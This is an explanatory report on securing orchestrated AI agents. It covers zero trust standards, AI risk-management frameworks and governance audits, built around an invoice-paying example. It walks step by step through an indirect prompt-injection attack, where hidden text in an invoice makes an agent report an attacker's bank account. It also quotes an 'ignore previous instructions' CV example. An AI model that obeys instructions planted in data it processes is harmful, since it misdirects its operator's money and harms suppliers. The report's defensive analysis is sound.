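# Frameworks for secure AI orchestration and their relation to zero trust and AI governance standards

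## AI orchestration and the zero trust model

AI orchestration means running several AI agents and software tools together on one task. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out with some independence. It acts by calling tools, such as a database query, an email service or a bank's payment interface. The orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, hands out the work and collects the results.

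A group of AI agents working together can move money, change records and send messages in a company's name while taking in text from outside the company. Zero trust is a security model that US federal agencies and many companies already apply to their other computer systems. It requires a system to check every request on its own merits, whatever network or owner the request comes from. Whether that is enough for a group of agents depends on what the system checks.

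### An invoice-paying system

Paying invoices is a good test case because the process is easy to describe and mistakes cost money. A company's accounts clerk tells an orchestrator to pay the month's approved invoices. The orchestrator directs three agents. The reading agent opens the invoices emailed by suppliers and extracts each supplier's name, the amount and the bank account. The records agent checks each invoice against the company's purchase orders, which record what it ordered and at what price. The payments agent instructs the bank to pay.

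One invoice contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to pay into an attacker's account. The manager who approved the invoice did not see this line, but the reading agent's model receives it. The supplier and the amount are genuine. If the reading agent reports the attacker's account number as the supplier's, the remaining steps run as usual and the money goes to the attacker.

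### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Security specialists call this attack prompt injection. The model is given text as data but follows it as an instruction. The invoice is an example of the indirect form, in which the attacker has no access to the system and plants the text where the system will read it. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives a similar example. A recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and one candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

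The article's title refers to an older attack on databases, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack by specifying in advance which part of a query is data, which the database engine then never executes. A language model has no equivalent division between instructions and data. It predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, including both the company's instructions and the supplier's invoice. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training a model to give priority to its instructions or by marking outside text as data. Filters that look for known phrases help less because an attacker can always reword. David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely and should focus on fixed, non-AI safeguards that limit what the system can do.

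David C also recommends thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a program that can be led to misuse its legitimate access for someone who lacks that access. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

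Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own permission, with no way to indicate which one it was using. The user supplied a file name, and the compiler used its own permission to write to that file. In the invoice case, the account number corresponds to the file name. Hardy proposed replacing names with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to write to it. Users could then direct output only to places where they may already write. David C accepts that engineers can repair a conventional program in such ways, but calls language models "inherently confusable". A company that connects one to its bank should assume that an attacker may be able to use anything the model can access.

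### The zero trust model

Organisations traditionally defended their networks at the edge, using a firewall to keep outsiders out. Anyone logged in inside the network could reach many systems, so an intruder who got past the edge could move between machines with little to stop them. The Jericho Forum publicised the weakness of this approach in 2004, and John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" while at the research firm Forrester.

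The usual reference for zero trust is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the defenders treat as already compromised. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its current task needs. For instance, an agent that reads invoices should be able to read the invoice mailbox but not delete mail or call the bank.

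The publication sets out seven tenets, as an ideal that an organisation may not reach in full:

1. Every data source and computing service is a resource to protect. In the invoice system that covers the mailbox, the purchase-order database and the bank interface.
2. All communication needs protection, wherever it starts. A request from inside the company's network has to meet the same requirements as one from outside.
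3. Access lasts for one session and carries the least privilege that will do the job. Permission to use one resource does not open another.
4. A dynamic policy determines access. It can take in the requester's identity, the state of its device or software, its past behaviour, the time of day and reports of attacks under way.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of every device and application it owns or works with, and trusts none of them by default.
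6. Authentication (establishing who is asking) and authorisation (establishing what they may do) come before access. The system may repeat them during a session, for example after unusual activity.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its assets, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve its security.

These tenets cover work inside an organisation or with partner organisations. Rose and colleagues exclude anonymous public-facing processes, because an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders. An inbox that accepts invoices from any sender comes close to being such a process.

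Three components put the tenets into effect. The policy engine decides whether to grant a request. The policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the communication path and issuing any credential for the session. NIST refers to the engine and administrator together as the policy decision point. The policy enforcement point sits between the requester and the resource, where it forwards requests to the administrator and starts, monitors and ends the connection.

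Rose and colleagues compare an "implicit trust zone" to the boarding area of an airport. Everyone there has passed the security checkpoint, so everyone counts as trusted, and the checkpoint cannot apply any further rules to them. The goal of zero trust is to make this zone as small as possible by moving the enforcement point close to the resource.

The policy engine reaches its decisions through what the publication calls a trust algorithm, which has five groups of inputs:

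- the request itself, including the resource wanted and the software making the request
- a database of subjects, meaning people and programs, with their attributes and privileges
- a database of the organisation's devices and software and their known condition
- the resource's own requirements, such as a second login factor or a ban on overseas addresses
- threat intelligence, meaning information about current attacks and malicious software

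An organisation can set the algorithm up as a checklist, in which a request must meet every criterion, or as a weighted score with a threshold for each resource. It must also choose whether to evaluate each request alone or against the requester's recent history. Evaluating requests alone is faster, but Rose and colleagues warn that an attack may then go unnoticed "if it stays within a subject's allowed role". With history, the engine can detect when a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day asks for more than 100, or when an accountant tries to reach the financial system in the middle of the night from an unfamiliar place. Rose and colleagues prefer using history but accept that an organisation's existing infrastructure may not support it.

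### Services that call one another

Most of the traffic in an orchestrated system runs between programs. NIST covers that pattern in a later document, Special Publication 800-207A, *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023). It deals with applications made up of many small services that call one another across a network, often from different data centres. The document is about conventional software, but a group of agents has much the same structure.

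They recommend five checks while the application runs. The services encrypt every connection between them. Each service proves its identity to the other with a short-lived cryptographic credential. A policy determines whether one service may call the other. The system authenticates the person on whose behalf the call is made and gives the services a token representing that person. Finally, it checks that this person may act on the requested resource.

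Services authenticate once per connection because doing so for every request, though ideal, would cause too much delay. They keep connections short, in some configurations 15 to 30 minutes. The user's token is still checked at every hop. Deciding how authority should pass from the clerk to an orchestrator and on to further agents is harder, and the token alone does not settle it.

The enforcement point is a proxy beside each service, a small program through which all the service's traffic passes. Chandramouli and Butcher say these proxies should be impossible to bypass and independent of the application's code. That independence is useful with agents because a planted instruction can change what a model does without changing the proxy's rules. The rules can also be fairly specific. In one of their examples, a service may call another only to read data from the second service's public path.

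The proxies therefore examine which service is calling which, for what user, and with what type of operation. Chandramouli and Butcher mention a further tier of policy that applies to the content of a request, such as an account number in a payment order. This tier can include checks on the content's meaning, but it is outside the scope of their document.

### A warning from 2020

Section 5.7 of SP 800-207 (Rose et al., 2020) covers artificial intelligence and other automated programs that manage network security, sometimes in place of a human administrator. When it was published in August 2020, how to authenticate these programs was "an open issue". The section warns that an attacker might induce or coerce an agent into performing a task the attacker has no privilege to perform. It adds that an agent may face weaker authentication requirements than a person, for example a simple key where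 a human administrator would need a second login factor, and that an attacker might steal the agent's credentials and impersonate it.

This is the confused deputy problem, although the section doesn't call it that, described two years before anyone coined the term "prompt injection". The section covers only agents that administer the zero trust system; an agent that pays invoices is an ordinary subject making ordinary requests. The section recommends regular retuning for mistakes an agent might make by itself, such as taking an attack for normal activity, but offers no specific remedy for an agent that an attacker has tricked.

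### The fraudulent payment, step by step

Suppose that the company has built everything the two NIST publications describe.

The clerk signs in from a company laptop with a password and a second factor. The policy engine confirms that the clerk is an employee, the laptop is in good condition and the sign-in falls within normal working hours. The system then issues a token that represents the clerk to the other services.

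Next, the reading agent requests access to the invoice mailbox. Its credential is valid and its role includes reading that mailbox, so the enforcement point opens the connection. The hidden line enters the model's input, and the model returns the attacker's account number as the supplier's. When the agent passes this result to the orchestrator, both services authenticate and encrypt the connection, and policy allows the call. The false account number reaches the orchestrator unchanged because encryption protects it from alteration in transit.

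The records agent, which has permission to read purchase orders, finds the right one. The supplier and amount match. A purchase order shows what the company agreed to buy, so this check does not verify where the money should go.

The orchestrator then instructs the payments agent, which requests access to the bank interface. The trust algorithm checks its inputs. The payments agent is a known subject with permission to make payments, and its software is in the expected state. The clerk whose token it carries is authorized to pay invoices. The request meets the bank interface's requirements, and the threat intelligence feed contains nothing relevant, so the enforcement point opens the connection and the bank pays the attacker.

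The identity, permission and connection checks all passed correctly. The fault lay in the source of the account number, which no check examined. Chandramouli and Butcher justify user authentication by saying that a user's action triggers every application request. In the invoice case, the clerk triggered the run, but a stranger's email determined the account, and the payment still went out under the clerk's authority.

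A policy engine that uses past activity has a better chance of stopping this payment. It would probably stop a payments agent that began sending hundreds of transfers at midnight. But this payment is part of a normal monthly batch, sent at the usual hour and for the expected amount, and only the account is new. To detect that, the engine would need to receive account numbers and compare them with earlier ones. A company can add such a rule, but neither NIST publication calls for one.

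Zero trust still limits the damage. The reading agent cannot call the bank directly, and the payments agent cannot open personnel files, so the attacker gains a misdirected payment but not access to the rest of the network. Limiting the damage matters a good deal if David C is right that some prompt injection will always get through. But a security framework should provide more than that, because the company has still paid a criminal.

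The question for each AI orchestration framework is what it requires, and of whom, to stop a payment to the wrong account when every agent is genuine, every permission is valid and every connection is secure. Researchers have proposed designs that would prevent outside text from determining which account is paid, but a framework might not require them.

### Zero trust planning in US agencies

It is generous to assume that a company has fully implemented both publications. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the zero trust plans of 22 large civilian agencies. Its report *Cybersecurity* (2026) found that five had addressed the selected guidance as of August 2026 and 17 had not fully done so.

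GAO interviewed agency officials and compared each agency's plan with selected guidance from NIST and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs agencies' spending and management. The criteria included identifying the actors and assets in the agency's computer systems, documenting who is responsible for the work, and rating the maturity of zero trust on the most important systems. OMB had been urging agencies to address the last criterion for some time. According to Federal News Network's *Agencies prep for next phase of 'zero trust' cyber upgrades*, agencies had to submit updated plans in November 2024 with particular attention to high-value assets and high-impact systems.

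Agencies fall short of federal zero trust guidance mostly in the detail of their plans. *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that 20 agencies had fully developed plans, NASA had a partial one, and the Department of Health and Human Services had no central plan. The department's officials explained that because it is large and federated, they were tracking progress across its component agencies instead. Thirteen agencies had documented everything OMB wanted on the maturity of important systems, six had documented part of it, and three had documented none. The Departments of Transportation, Labor and Veterans Affairs, the General Services Administration, and the Social Security Administration met all the guidance.

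Officials gave GAO numerous reasons, including limited staffing and funding. GAO made 40 recommendations to the 17 agencies. Thirteen agencies agreed, and the other four neither agreed nor disagreed.

The headline of Bracken's article goes further than the audit. GAO assessed plans, and an agency with an incomplete plan may still have strong protections on many systems. GAO also notes that agencies continue to put zero trust into practice. But one of the gaps bears directly on AI agents. GAO told several departments, including Agriculture, Education and Energy, to finish identifying the actors in their systems. Rose and colleagues count programs as well as people among the subjects that request access, and point out that a policy engine cannot judge a request without the information to identify who or what is making it. An organisation that has not identified its existing actors is therefore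 poorly prepared to add a payments agent.

### The kinds of document

GAO could hold federal agencies to NIST's publications because OMB directs those agencies to plan for zero trust, but a private company is free to ignore SP 800-207. The documents on AI orchestration also differ in whether organisations must follow them, and in which part of an organisation's work they govern.

| Kind of document | What it governs | Possible effect on the invoice system |
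|---|---|---|
| Management-system standard | How an organisation runs a process, such as managing AI risk | A named manager answers for the risk of misdirected payments and reviews it regularly |
| Control catalogue | Individual safeguards, from which an organisation selects | The company adopts a limit on what the payments agent may do, and an auditor can check it |
| Design guide | How the parts of a system fit together | An enforcement point goes between the payments agent and the bank |
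| Protocol | The messages that programs exchange | The payments agent presents a credential in a fixed format, or the connection fails |
| Law | Duties that a public authority can enforce | The company or its software supplier risks a penalty for neglecting a required measure |

SP 800-207 is a design guide, and Rose and colleagues stress that it is not a single deployment plan, since organisations differ in their data and business. Control catalogues can be very long, so their publishers sometimes issue overlays, which are sets of controls selected and adjusted for one kind of system.

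Compliance with one kind of document is weak evidence of compliance with the others. A company could fully meet a management-system standard, with a risk register, a responsible manager and a yearly review, and still run the invoice system as described above, if its managers had considered the risk of prompt injection and accepted it.

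## Managing AI risk across an organisation: NIST, ISO and Singapore

A company's managers have to decide whether to accept the risk of a misdirected payment or spend money on reducing it. Three frameworks describe how an organisation should make such decisions about AI. NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI, in December 2023. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework specifically for AI agents. All three are voluntary, although a customer can make any of them a condition of a contract.

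### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* defines risk as a combined measure of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. The consequences may fall on individuals, communities, organisations, society or the environment, so the framework covers more than security. It lists seven characteristics that a trustworthy AI system should have: it should be valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair.

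The work falls into four functions, which break down into 72 outcomes:

- Govern concerns the organisation as a whole. The company keeps an inventory of its AI systems, documents who is responsible for which risks, trains those people and makes its executives answerable for decisions to deploy. It also needs a policy on software and data from third parties.
- Map establishes the context of one system, including its purpose, its users, the likely cost of errors and the amount of risk the organisation will bear. For the invoice system, this is where someone should notice that the reading agent takes in text from strangers. By the end, the company should know enough to decide whether to go ahead at all.
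- Measure means testing the system against the characteristics of trustworthy AI, both before deployment and regularly afterwards, and tracking known risks over time.
- Manage means ranking the risks and responding to them. The company can mitigate a risk, transfer it (through insurance, for example), avoid it by not using the system, or accept it. It documents whatever risk remains and prepares to shut the system down if necessary.

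NIST allows the functions in any order, though most organisations would set up Govern and then start on Map. An organisation can also select only some of the outcomes. NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its objectives. But it does say that where serious harm is imminent or already happening, or the risk is catastrophic, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk. A misdirected supplier payment would rarely be that serious.

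NIST covers "secure and resilient" in two paragraphs. A system is secure if it maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability "through protection mechanisms that prevent unauthorized access and use". It is resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events, or at least degrade safely. Common security concerns include adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause model errors), data poisoning (tampering with training data) and the theft of models or training data.

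The definition of security fits the fraudulent payment badly, because the payments agent had permission to pay and the inbox accepts invoices from anyone. A company that equates security with the absence of unauthorised access could conclude that its system is secure. Resilience is more useful here because NIST extends it to unexpected or adversarial use of the model or its data. The passage refers readers to two other NIST documents for methods, the Cybersecurity Framework and the Risk Management Framework for information systems. The corresponding outcome under Measure is that the organisation has evaluated and documented the system's security and resilience, but it specifies no test or pass mark.

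In July 2024 NIST added the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1). A profile applies the framework to one technology or sector, and this one describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Its coverage of information security includes attackers' use of AI, which can help them find and exploit software flaws, and attacks on AI models through data poisoning and direct or indirect prompt injection. Security researchers had already used indirect prompt injection, the method in the invoice case, to steal proprietary data and run malicious code on a remote machine.

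The profile suggests actions for each risk and links them to the outcomes of the main framework. One is red-teaming, in which testers attack their own organisation's system, including by prompt injection. This makes the framework more testable. The company could send itself a hundred doctored invoices and count how many lead to wrong payments. It would still have to decide how many failures are too many and what to build if the system fails. The profile's only guidance on that is that conventional cybersecurity practices "may need to adapt or evolve".

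As of December 2026, version 1.0 of the AI RMF is still current, but NIST is revising it. Some of the changes have little to do with agents. According to NIST's web edition of the *AI RMF 1.0*, the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. That would affect, for example, the Govern outcome on the diversity of risk assessment teams, but it gives NIST no reason to change the security passages.

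NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page also announces a profile for critical infrastructure, for which the agency released a concept note in April 2026. The current guidance has become slightly harder to find because US agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "AI". NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017, updated 30 September 2026) lists the framework under its old name.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and certification

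ISO/IEC 42001 covers many of the same topics, but its main clauses are requirements, and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets them. The requirements apply to an organisation's "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which it directs its work on AI. In the invoice case, this system consists of the responsibilities, documents and reviews covering the three agents.

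Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. They follow the order of ISO's other management-system standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, so a company already certified to one of them can reuse many of its procedures.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | Example from the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Identify relevant issues and interested parties, and set the scope of the management system | The scope includes the accounts payable department |
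| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | The finance director answers for the invoice agents |
| 6. Planning | Assess AI risks and impacts, choose treatments and set objectives | Managers assess the risk of a misdirected payment |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, training and properly controlled documents | Clerks learn how hidden instructions work |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, and repeat the assessments at planned intervals and after significant changes | Adding a fourth agent triggers a new assessment |
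| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, conduct internal audits and hold management reviews | An internal auditor samples past payments |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures to meet the requirements and keep improving | After a fraud, the company finds the cause and changes the process |

Most of the substance is in clause 6. The organisation sets criteria for acceptable risk, identifies its risks, and analyses the consequences and realistic likelihood of each. It then compares the results with its criteria and chooses treatments. It must also assess what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and societies. In the invoice case, this assessment would consider the supplier, who goes unpaid when the money reaches the wrong account and, if small, might suffer more than the company.

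Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups: AI policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system life cycle, data, information for interested parties, the use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. An organisation doesn't have to adopt all of them. It first works out which controls its chosen risk treatments need, and may take them from any source or design its own. It then compares its selection with Annex A to check that it hasn't missed any necessary controls. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies what was included and left out. Designated managers approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

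An auditor can check the statement against the facts, for example by asking to see the payments agent's event logs if the statement includes them. Another Annex A control is a documented process for recording where the data in an AI system came from (its provenance). If the company applied this to incoming invoices as well as training data, its records would show that the false account number arrived by email, which would help an investigator after the fraud. Blocking the payment would require a rule at the bank interface, and Annex A contains no such rule.

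A certificate means that an auditor found, from a sample of evidence, that an organisation's management system met the standard within a stated scope, but it does not establish that any particular AI system is secure, accurate or fair. A company could hold a valid certificate for the chatbot on its website while its invoice agents fall outside the scope. Even if the agents are in scope, the auditor examines whether managers assessed the risk by a consistent method and acted on the result.

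Much therefore depends on whether the auditor knows enough about AI to challenge a weak assessment. In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006 for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements to those of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems (ISO, 2025). According to BSI's page on the British edition, *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because this certification market is new. Product certification is a separate activity under ISO/IEC 17065, though ISO notes that certifiers can include 42006 in a wider scheme that covers products.

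ISO/IEC 27090 gives technical advice on security threats specific to AI systems, and applies to organisations of every size that develop or use them. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), gives its publication date as 14 October 2026. According to ISO27001security's specialist guide, *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. It spends about a page on each, explaining what the attack is, what it could lead to, and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex maps the attacks to stages of a system's life cycle and to the assets at risk.

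ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so a company would use it as a source of controls for its statement of applicability. ISO27001security criticises it for concentrating on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and largely disregarding bugs, design flaws and insiders. In invoice payment, for example, if the reading agent misreads an account number on a poor scan, the money may go to a stranger with no attacker involved. A company that used 27090 alone might not have planned for that error.

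### Singapore's framework for agents

NIST and ISO wrote their frameworks before many companies had agents that could spend money. IMDA's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI begins with such agents. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, announced it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. The ministry's statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), says it builds on a general AI framework from 2020 and recommends both technical and non-technical measures. *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, calls it the world's first governance framework designed specifically for AI agents.

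The first of the framework's four dimensions is to assess and bound the risks upfront. An organisation considers whether a task suits an agent, given how much error the task can tolerate, which data and outside systems the agent would reach, whether it could change records or only read them, and whether anyone could reverse its actions. Invoice payments, for example, are hard to reverse, since a company may never recover money sent to a fraudster. The organisation then limits the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data.

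The second dimension is making humans meaningfully accountable. The organisation divides responsibility among its staff and suppliers, and defines checkpoints at which an agent must stop until a person approves the next step. A known weakness of approval is automation bias, which NIST's Generative AI Profile describes as excessive deference to automated systems. For example, a clerk who has approved several hundred correct payments in a row may stop checking them.

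The third dimension is technical controls and processes, which include testing an agent before release, restricting it to approved services and monitoring it in use.

The fourth dimension is end-user responsibility. The framework distinguishes people who deal with an agent from people who use agents in their own work. In the invoice case, a supplier who asks an agent about a late payment belongs to the first group and the accounts clerk to the second. Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains that the organisation should tell the first group that it uses agents, describe the agents' limits, and provide a human contact for problems. For the second group, the priority is training.

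A framework for agents must cover what a system can do as well as what it produces. The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 can be applied to a payments agent, but their users have to work out that permissions and reversibility are central. Singapore's framework names both at the start. Its advice to limit access to tools and data is close to the principle of least privilege, so anyone who follows it will already have done part of a zero trust design.

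IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026 after industry feedback, adding best practices and case studies. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias among the topics covered. The first two matter to any company that buys its orchestrator and agents from different suppliers.

Even this more specific framework leaves important choices to the designer. Suppose the company requires the clerk to approve every large payment on a screen that shows the supplier's name and the amount. The clerk would approve the fraudulent payment because both are correct. If the screen also showed the account number beside the one last used for that supplier, and flagged the difference, the clerk would have a reasonable chance of catching the fraud. Both designs include a human checkpoint, but the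 second comes much closer to what IMDA means by meaningful accountability.

### The misdirected payment in a risk register

A risk register lists an organisation's risks, who owns each one and what the organisation is doing about them. NIST's draft *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) covers how these registers should inform senior managers, and recommends feeding the registers for information technology into a single risk profile for the whole enterprise. The announcement of the draft, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (NIST, 2026), includes AI among the technologies in scope. It also advises organisations to state technical risks in terms of money, mission and reputation so that executives can compare them with other risks. Comments on the draft close on 7 December.

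An entry for the invoice system might look like this, with illustrative figures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Text in an incoming invoice leads the reading agent to report a false bank account, and the payments agent pays it |
| Owner | Finance director, with the head of IT responsible for maintaining the controls |
| Likelihood | One successful fraud every two years |
| Harm | $30,000 per fraud after recoveries, and a supplier left unpaid; at worst $900,000, the value of a monthly batch |
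| Treatment | Mitigate: the bank interface accepts payments only to accounts on a verified supplier list, and staff confirm any change to the list by calling a number already on file |
| Remaining risk | One successful fraud every 20 years, which the finance director accepts |
| Evidence | Red-team results, log of refused payments, records of confirmation calls, signed acceptance of the remaining risk |
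| Review | Every six months, and after any change of model, agent or tool |

The finance director owns the risk because they control the payment process and its budget. The IT department is the wrong owner because its staff have no authority to decide how much fraud the company can tolerate. NIST's framework makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires designated managers to accept whatever risk remains. The supplier of the language model may have duties under its contract, but the company would still bear the loss first.

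Likelihood is the hardest field to fill in. If the company expects ten doctored invoices a year, and 5 per cent of those used in red-team tests succeed, it can expect 0.5 successful frauds a year, or one every two years on average. At $30,000 each, the expected loss is $15,000 a year.

This calculation is less exact than it looks. It assumes that attackers will be no better than the company's testers and that each attempt is independent of the last, but an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it. NIST acknowledges that there is no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk, and warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use. The average also hides the worst case, in which a planted instruction redirects a whole month's payments, so the entry records that case separately.

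The company has four options. It could avoid the risk by having clerks enter account numbers again, though it would lose much of the benefit of automation. Insurance would transfer some of the loss, if the policy covers payments the company's own software made. Accepting the risk would cost an expected $15,000 a year. The supplier list cuts the expected loss to 0.05 × $30,000, or $1,500 a year, so it saves $13,500 a year and is worthwhile if it costs less than that to run. A cautious finance director might pay more because of the worst case.

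The list works because the account number no longer comes from the invoice. A hidden instruction can still change what the reading agent reports, but the bank interface will reject any account that is not on the list. Some risk remains because someone could trick the staff who maintain the list.

The register would not show where a payment rule is enforced unless someone thought to record it. The company could write "pay only accounts on the verified list" into the payments agent's instructions, or enforce the rule in conventional software between the agent and the bank. If the rule exists only in the agent's instructions, a planted instruction may override it. Both versions could be recorded as "payments restricted to verified accounts", so an assessor would need to ask where the restriction is enforced, and ideally try to break it, before relying on the entry.

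The evidence also varies in value. A log of refused payments, together with a test in which the interface rejected a false account, shows that the control works, while minutes of a meeting show only that managers discussed the risk.

NIST and ISO would also permit the company to do nothing. If its managers had set a tolerance of $20,000 a year for payment fraud, they could write "accept" under treatment, attach the same analysis, and still follow the AI RMF and meet ISO/IEC 42001. Singapore's framework supports that choice less because it recommends human checkpoints and limits on agents, but companies can disregard this guidance.

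### Comparison with zero trust

Zero trust deals with access, but an AI system can cause harm in many ways that involve no improper access. The Generative AI Profile warns that language models may perform worse in languages other than English. If the reading agent makes more mistakes with invoices in Vietnamese, the company will pay Vietnamese suppliers late more often, even though every identity and permission check passes. If the company had worked through Map and Measure, or carried out the impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001, it would have a reason to look for the difference in accuracy and a person responsible for correcting it.

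Misuse by authorised staff presents a similar difficulty. A clerk with permission to use the reading agent might use it to produce a convincing false invoice. Access rules could stop the clerk from also approving the invoice, but they would not detect that it was false. The three frameworks address this kind of harm through acceptable-use policies, training and oversight. These measures are less certain to work than a technical block, but they cover situations where no one has a precise rule to enforce.

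Assigning responsibility to people is also useful in zero trust. Where a policy engine scores requests, someone has to choose the threshold for each resource, and a risk register gives them a basis for choosing. If the finance director will tolerate very little payment fraud, the bank interface should have a high threshold and perhaps a second check on any new account. If nobody makes that decision, engineers end up setting the company's risk tolerance by default.

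Conversely, an organisation can conform to all three frameworks without checking each request. The managers in the register entry review the risk every six months. Between reviews, the invoice system might make a thousand payments, any of which could go to the wrong account. Zero trust requires a decision each time an agent seeks access, so it operates at the same speed as the agents. A company needs both these decisions and the review. It also needs the bank interface to check the account number, which the three frameworks also don't require.

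### Whether the frameworks are too general

One criticism of these frameworks is that they are too general to test. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a reference on software quality, describes the framework as a process for managing risk, with no fixed set of controls. Two competent assessors could disagree about whether the company has adequately "evaluated and documented" the invoice system's security, and the text would not settle the matter. NIST had no evidence that the framework works when it published version 1.0, and left evaluation of its effectiveness, including how to measure improvements in trustworthiness, to future work.

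The usual reply is that architecture belongs in other documents. A framework meant for hospitals, banks and software companies can't specify how an agent should connect to a bank, and such details would soon be out of date. Partly for this reason, NIST keeps its technical material separate, and can revise it faster. In November 2026, while it was still revising the AI RMF, NIST released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that concentrates on agentic systems and their mitigations (NIST, 2026).

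Other organisations have tried to link the AI RMF's general outcomes to specific controls. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matches the outcomes with entries in a large control catalogue and records whether the two partly overlap or one falls within the other. Saxton's *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (2026) compares all 72 outcomes with a separate set of controls for adopting AI and finds that individual controls meet 47 of them directly and 25 in part. These mappings make the AI RMF easier to audit, but they depend on how their publishers interpret the outcomes, so a company that passes an audit under one mapping might not pass under another.

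Industry regulators can be more specific. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the US, gave its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, including in payments. OCC (2026) has separate components on permitted use, human control, testing, suppliers and internal audit, and illustrative risk tiers for agents. An examiner could use it to question the bank that receives the company's payment instruction, but it doesn't apply to the company itself unless the company is also a bank.

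The reply explains convincingly how to divide the subject among documents, but it defends a company that adopts only the general one less convincingly. ISO/IEC 42001 offers some protection here because the statement of applicability has to include every control the organisation's treatments need, and an auditor can ask why nothing in it addresses prompt injection. The AI RMF has no equivalent step, and a company can follow it without opening any of the technical documents it refers to. For a US company, the most relevant of these will probably be NIST's cybersecurity profile and control overlays for AI, which turn general outcomes into safeguards engineers can build.

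## NIST's cybersecurity profile and control overlays for AI

NIST is writing two sets of documents to help organisations secure AI systems. The Cyber AI Profile lists security outcomes to aim for, and a series of control overlays will select the safeguards that produce them. Both build on publications that many security teams already use, and both were still unfinished in late 2026.

### Profiles and overlays

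The profile starts from the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, NIST's voluntary guide to managing cybersecurity risk. The CSF has six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. These divide into categories and then into 106 subcategories, each of which describes an outcome but not how to achieve it. For example, PR.AA-05, in the Protect function, calls for an organisation to set out access permissions in a policy, enforce and review them, and follow least privilege and separation of duties. A community profile goes through these outcomes and notes what differs for a particular industry or technology.

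An overlay starts from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. US federal agencies must select their controls from it, and private companies may use it too. Each control is an instruction, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, RA-5 requires scans for software vulnerabilities at a frequency the organisation chooses. Many controls also have enhancements, numbered in brackets, such as SC-7(10), which adds protection against data theft to the general control on network boundaries. Its companion, SP 800-53B, groups the controls into low, moderate and high baselines according to how much harm a security failure would do. An overlay adapts a baseline to a particular kind of system. It can add or drop controls, fill in the blanks, change the wording or explain how a control applies.

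For PR.AA-05, the profile advises applying least privilege to agents and lists AC-6 (Least Privilege) as one way to do so. An overlay entry for AC-6 would explain what least privilege covers in an AI system. A security manager would use the profile to find gaps in the company's protection, and an engineer would use the overlay to close them.

### The draft Cyber AI Profile

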